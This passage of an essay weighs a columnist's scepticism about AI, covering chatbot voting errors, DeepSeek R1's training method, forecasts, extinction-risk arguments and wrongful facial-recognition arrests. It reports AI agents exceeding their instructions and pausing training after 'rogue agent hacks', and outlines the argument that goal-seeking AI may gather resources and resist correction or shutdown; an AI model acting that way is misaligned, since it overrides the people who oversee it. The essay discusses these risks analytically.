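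Malik's warning fits voting information better. Katie McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which took its questions from popular Google searches. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives the rates by chatbot as one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed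 parts of the findings.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, the Washington Post's Schaul and Duncan (2026) found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. Malik was right that fluent falsehoods would remain a problem, but "profound unreliability" describes only some uses of LLMs, and the audit he cited can't be used to identify which ones.

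### DeepSeek R1 and the cost of computing

Malik wrote in the same column that DeepSeek R1 was technically "no advance" on existing models. This was about right as a description of what R1 could do. OpenAI had previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek claimed only to match it. But DeepSeek also published a method, which Malik didn't discuss.

That method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a simple program checks each final answer. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right, scoring 1 each, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Training then gives each solution a weight equal to its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

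- a right solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7
- a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6

Training makes the steps in right solutions more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. An experimental version, R1-Zero, began without any worked examples of reasoning and went from about 16% to over 70% on a difficult American mathematics contest. The released R1 added worked examples and further training, partly to make its reasoning readable.

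Malik contrasted scientific breakthroughs with the "brute force strategy" of scaling up, and thought DeepSeek had cast doubt on that strategy. He had some reason to think scaling was limited, since much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps by August 2025, as Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). But better methods and more computing power work together, and reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

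DeepSeek showed that a company could match a given level of performance for less money, but its rivals went on spending more to surpass that level. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman said the American data centre buildout was set to be among the country's largest peacetime investment booms.

### The forecasts he called fantasy

In February 2025, Malik dismissed four forecasts as "fantasy claims" and wrote that each time one fails, another takes its place, though only one of the four was old enough to have failed.

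Malik's doubts were justified. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, but it was not. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete software tasks that take people about five hours, but only half the time.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Malik quoted the first half of the forecast, including the "may", but left out the second. OpenAI and Anthropic both released coding agents in 2025, and programmers were soon using them for real work, so the part he quoted came true in at least one trade. Evidence for a material change in output came later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice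 as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, "fantasy" was the wrong word for Altman's forecast about agents.

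Malik was right to doubt Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists. Hinton said that people should stop training them because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten, which Malik left out. Software has become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and decide which scans to order. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong. Following his advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse.

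Dario Amodei's claim about doubling the human lifespan was conditional. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of biological progress into the five to ten years after such AI exists, and that a doubled lifespan might be among the results. In January 2025 he gave a looser spoken version, closer to Malik's, which still depended on getting AI right. The deadline has not passed for either version, and nobody could observe a doubled lifespan within ten years anyway, since people would have to live to about 150 first. Malik had good reason to find the claim extravagant, but it had not been disproved.

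| Claim | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models do much worse than people on simple social questions | June 2022 | True of general models such as GPT-3; a specially trained model was already close to people |
| GPT-4 will make fewer errors than ChatGPT | December 2022 | Right |
| Improvement will be "incremental" | December 2022 | Far too low as an estimate of capability |
| ChatGPT cuts and pastes text | June 2023 | Wrong; later models have solved open mathematical problems |
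| Models have "negligible understanding of the real world" | 2023 and 2024 | Too strong for functional understanding, even then |
| AGI is "a long way" off | June 2023 | Not here yet, but the distance looks much shorter |
| No AGI in our grandchildren's lifetime (Booch, quoted by Malik) | November 2023 | Undecided, with little evidence in its favour |
| All LLMs are profoundly unreliable | February 2025 | Partly right; errors persist, but the audit he cited used known falsehoods |
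| DeepSeek R1 is technically "no advance" | February 2025 | About right on performance; overlooks its published training method |
| DeepSeek calls scaling into question | February 2025 | Costs fell for a given performance, but spending rose |
| Musk's forecast is fantasy | February 2025 | Right |
| Altman's forecast about agents is fantasy | February 2025 | Wrong, at least for programming |
| Hinton's forecast is fantasy | February 2025 | Right |
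| Amodei's forecast is fantasy | February 2025 | Too early to tell |

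## The argument that extinction warnings hide present harms

Malik's low estimate of AI's abilities supports his further argument that warnings of extinction are unfounded and draw attention away from harm AI already does. His main target was a one-sentence statement on extinction that AI executives and researchers signed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published it on 30 May.

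Malik makes five claims in response, spread over three columns. They concern the danger, the sincerity of the people who warn of it, how their warnings affect public attention, how the warnings affect who controls AI, and whether alignment can make AI safe. A reader could accept any one and reject the others.

### Whether extinction is mere speculation

In November 2023, Malik called the idea that machines may one day exercise power over humans "speculation unwarranted by current developments". He cited ChatGPT's poor grasp of the world and argued that harm rarely comes from tools themselves, but from people exploiting them.

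Even if that is true, people might exploit AI to cause a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accidents and misuse from the danger that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Its example of possible misuse is a drug-design program that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Malik's point about tools describes this danger but gives no reason to think it is small.

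The argument about AI with goals of its own starts with the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want a system to do. A system with almost any goal has reason to keep running and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. It may therefore resist attempts to correct it or switch it off, and those attempts may fail if it is far more capable than the people making them.

Malik's description of AI as a tool suited the ChatGPT of 2023, which mostly responded to questions. It suits AI agents less well, because an agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. The first step of the argument, that AI systems act in ways nobody asked for, is therefore no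 longer speculative. Such incidents are much weaker evidence for the last step, because people noticed and intervened.

Malik could reply that people decided to build and release the agents. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that we can prevent disaster by correcting human failings such as recklessness. They object that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim becomes trivially true. It is then no help in choosing precautions, and choosing them may require studying how AI could escape control.

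Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, make a better case against the extinction scenario than Malik does. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, manufacturing and much else were automated, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. Agüera y Arcas had credited LaMDA with a good deal of understanding, so a person can doubt the extinction scenario without sharing Malik's view of meaning.

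Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could manipulate people or find its own resources, so the chances to intervene before anyone builds one matter more. The warnings are partly meant to persuade people to take those chances.

### Whether the builders believe their own warnings

In June 2023, Malik asked why executives who thought their products so dangerous kept spending billions on them. He compared them to a drug addict who pleads for enforced rehab. The comparison weakens his argument, because an addict who pleads for rehab may be sincere.

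Competition can put companies in a similar position. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it keeps building AI and 12% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. It then has a reason to continue, even if it finds a 10% chance frightening. Its rivals can reason the same way, so they may all continue even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

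A company could use this reasoning to excuse almost anything, so the signatories of the 2023 statement who had no AI product to sell are better evidence that the warnings are sincere. Malik named two prominent researchers who signed it, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had announced that month that he was leaving Google to speak freely, and Bengio was a university professor. Swoboda and colleagues note that politicians and people from civil society also signed. An executive's wish to flatter himself or raise his profits can't explain why these people signed. They could still be wrong, but Malik's question about motives doesn't show that they are.

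The companies have since slowed down a little. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's flotation, which raised $81 billion.

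Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, directly answered Malik's question. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also thinks a complete halt would be unworkable and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

But the delay will probably achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the group expects that AI research would be fully automated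 about two weeks later than otherwise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Malik was right that what AI builders say doesn't match what they do, but wrong to suggest that sincere builders would stop. Their behaviour is consistent with fearing both the technology and losing to a rival.

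### The distraction argument

Malik's most influential claim, which many other critics share, is that fears of extinction help hide more ordinary and more significant problems, such as surveillance and disinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat to humanity, some read about its present harms and some read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated various dangers on criteria such as how likely each was and how much it would matter.

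The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. One result, from the second experiment, favoured Malik. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in the third experiment thought present harms much more likely than existential ones.

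The participants came from Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, so they may not be typical of the public. They read a few items once, so the experiments can't measure the effect of years of coverage. The experiments also can't show what legislators, editors and funders do. A person can worry about every danger at once, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Richards and colleagues base their version of the argument on this scarcity.

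Swoboda and colleagues split the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing a bill about catastrophic risks. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

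They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. Work to remove bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so a reader may want to check their examples independently. The examples also can't show what governments would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on extreme dangers, and a different summit might have given more time to cases like Reid's.

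Extinction warnings may also be a poor way to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that such warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation, but that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. Disinformation, for instance, could weaken a government's response to a pandemic. Anyone who accepts this argument has another reason to work on the problems Malik cares about.

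On current evidence, extinction warnings do not seem to distract the public from present harms, and there is no proof that they distract institutions. Malik offered no evidence about either. His better argument, that present harms deserve more attention than they get, could be true even if extinction warnings did not contribute to the neglect.

### The Egbert manoeuvre

Malik accused technology companies of using the same tactic as the leaders in Wells's 1914 novel. Those leaders set up a world government to end an atomic war, and King Egbert remarks that "the governed will show their consent by silence".

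Malik's evidence came from emails that OpenAI released in March 2024 in response to Elon Musk's lawsuit. In one, written in January 2016, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". Malik concluded that fear had become a cover for avoiding scrutiny.

The emails do show that OpenAI's founders expected to become secretive despite the company's name. Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", a remark that Malik left out although it supports his case. But in the same email Sutskever also worried that an unscrupulous person could use open research to build unsafe AI. He had little reason to invent this fear in a private message to an ally, so it was probably real.

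A sincere fear can still lead people to take power from the public, as Egbert's did. But a company can keep the details of how a model works from the public and still let government inspectors examine them, so secrecy need not prevent democratic control.

A bill that Anthropic drafted is better evidence for Malik, because the company warned of great danger while privately proposing weak rules for itself. Politico published the bill in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), model evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

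Yet safety advocates led the criticism, arguing that the bill was too weak for the danger. In his essay the next month, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Critics can use an executive's warnings to demand stricter rules than the executive wants. Before that essay, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had criticised him for favouring modest transparency laws when, by his own estimate, powerful AI was only a year or two away.

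Warnings have also led to more scrutiny. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity as part of their legal argument, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

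Malik identified a real temptation for companies, and the leaked bill suggests Anthropic at least partly gave in to it. But he was wrong to treat it as the main effect of calling AI dangerous, because the same warnings have helped legislators and campaigners pressure the companies.

### Whose values and whose intentions

Malik objected to alignment because people disagree about values and because biased algorithms already match society's. But the definition he quotes, that AI is "aligned with human values and follows human intent", has two parts, and his objection applies mainly to the first. People who disagree about free speech can still agree on the separate question of whether a system did what anyone intended. For example, an agent that is asked to tidy a folder and deletes the family photographs has not served anyone's values.

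Biased algorithms often fail in this way too. Amazon built an experimental tool to find the best job applicants and trained it on past applications, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had not asked for that, and it abandoned the tool. Malik was right that the tool had absorbed a pattern from an unequal society, but copying human behaviour is different from being aligned with what people want.

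Better alignment with intentions would make Malik's question about power more urgent, because a surveillance system that did exactly what its owner wanted could be worse for everyone else than one that often failed. His objection therefore shows that alignment isn't enough to make AI good for society, but not that alignment fails or is unnecessary.

### Randal Quran Reid and moral outsourcing

Reid was wrongfully arrested in November 2022 on warrants that attributed his identification to "a credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. His family spent thousands of dollars on lawyers in Georgia and Louisiana before the case collapsed and he went free. In September 2023 he sued a detective and the sheriff of Jefferson Parish, Louisiana.

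There is no official count of such arrests in the United States, and police often don't disclose that they used the software. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025. Journalists have since reported at least three more, bringing the total to at least eleven. The three are the arrests of Trevis Williams in New York, Robert Dillon in Florida and Angela Lipps in Tennessee.

In June 2023 Malik wrote that all the people known to have been arrested in this way were black. That was true of the few cases then public, but it no longer holds, because Dillon and Lipps are white. Lipps spent more than five months in jail after a false match linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Most of the known victims are still black, and Malik's explanation that the software is worse at identifying people of colour is well supported. In 2019 the US National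 Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two black people or two Asian people than two white people.

Malik used Reid's case to explain moral outsourcing, the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term for blaming machines for human decisions. The software produced a false match, but people chose to trust it, described it to a judge as a credible source and ignored Reid's protests. An officer could have prevented the arrest by checking whether Reid had ever been to Louisiana.

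The remedy in a similar case supports Malik's diagnosis. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone on the basis of such a match alone. The rule changed what officers could do with a match, so it would protect people even if the software never improved.

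AI agents make moral outsourcing more tempting, because their owners can truthfully say that they did not choose a particular action. But people are often responsible for things they did not specifically choose. A dog's owner may be responsible for letting it loose, even though they did not choose for it to bite a child. Malik could therefore accept that AI systems sometimes cause harm nobody intended and still hold the companies that release them responsible.
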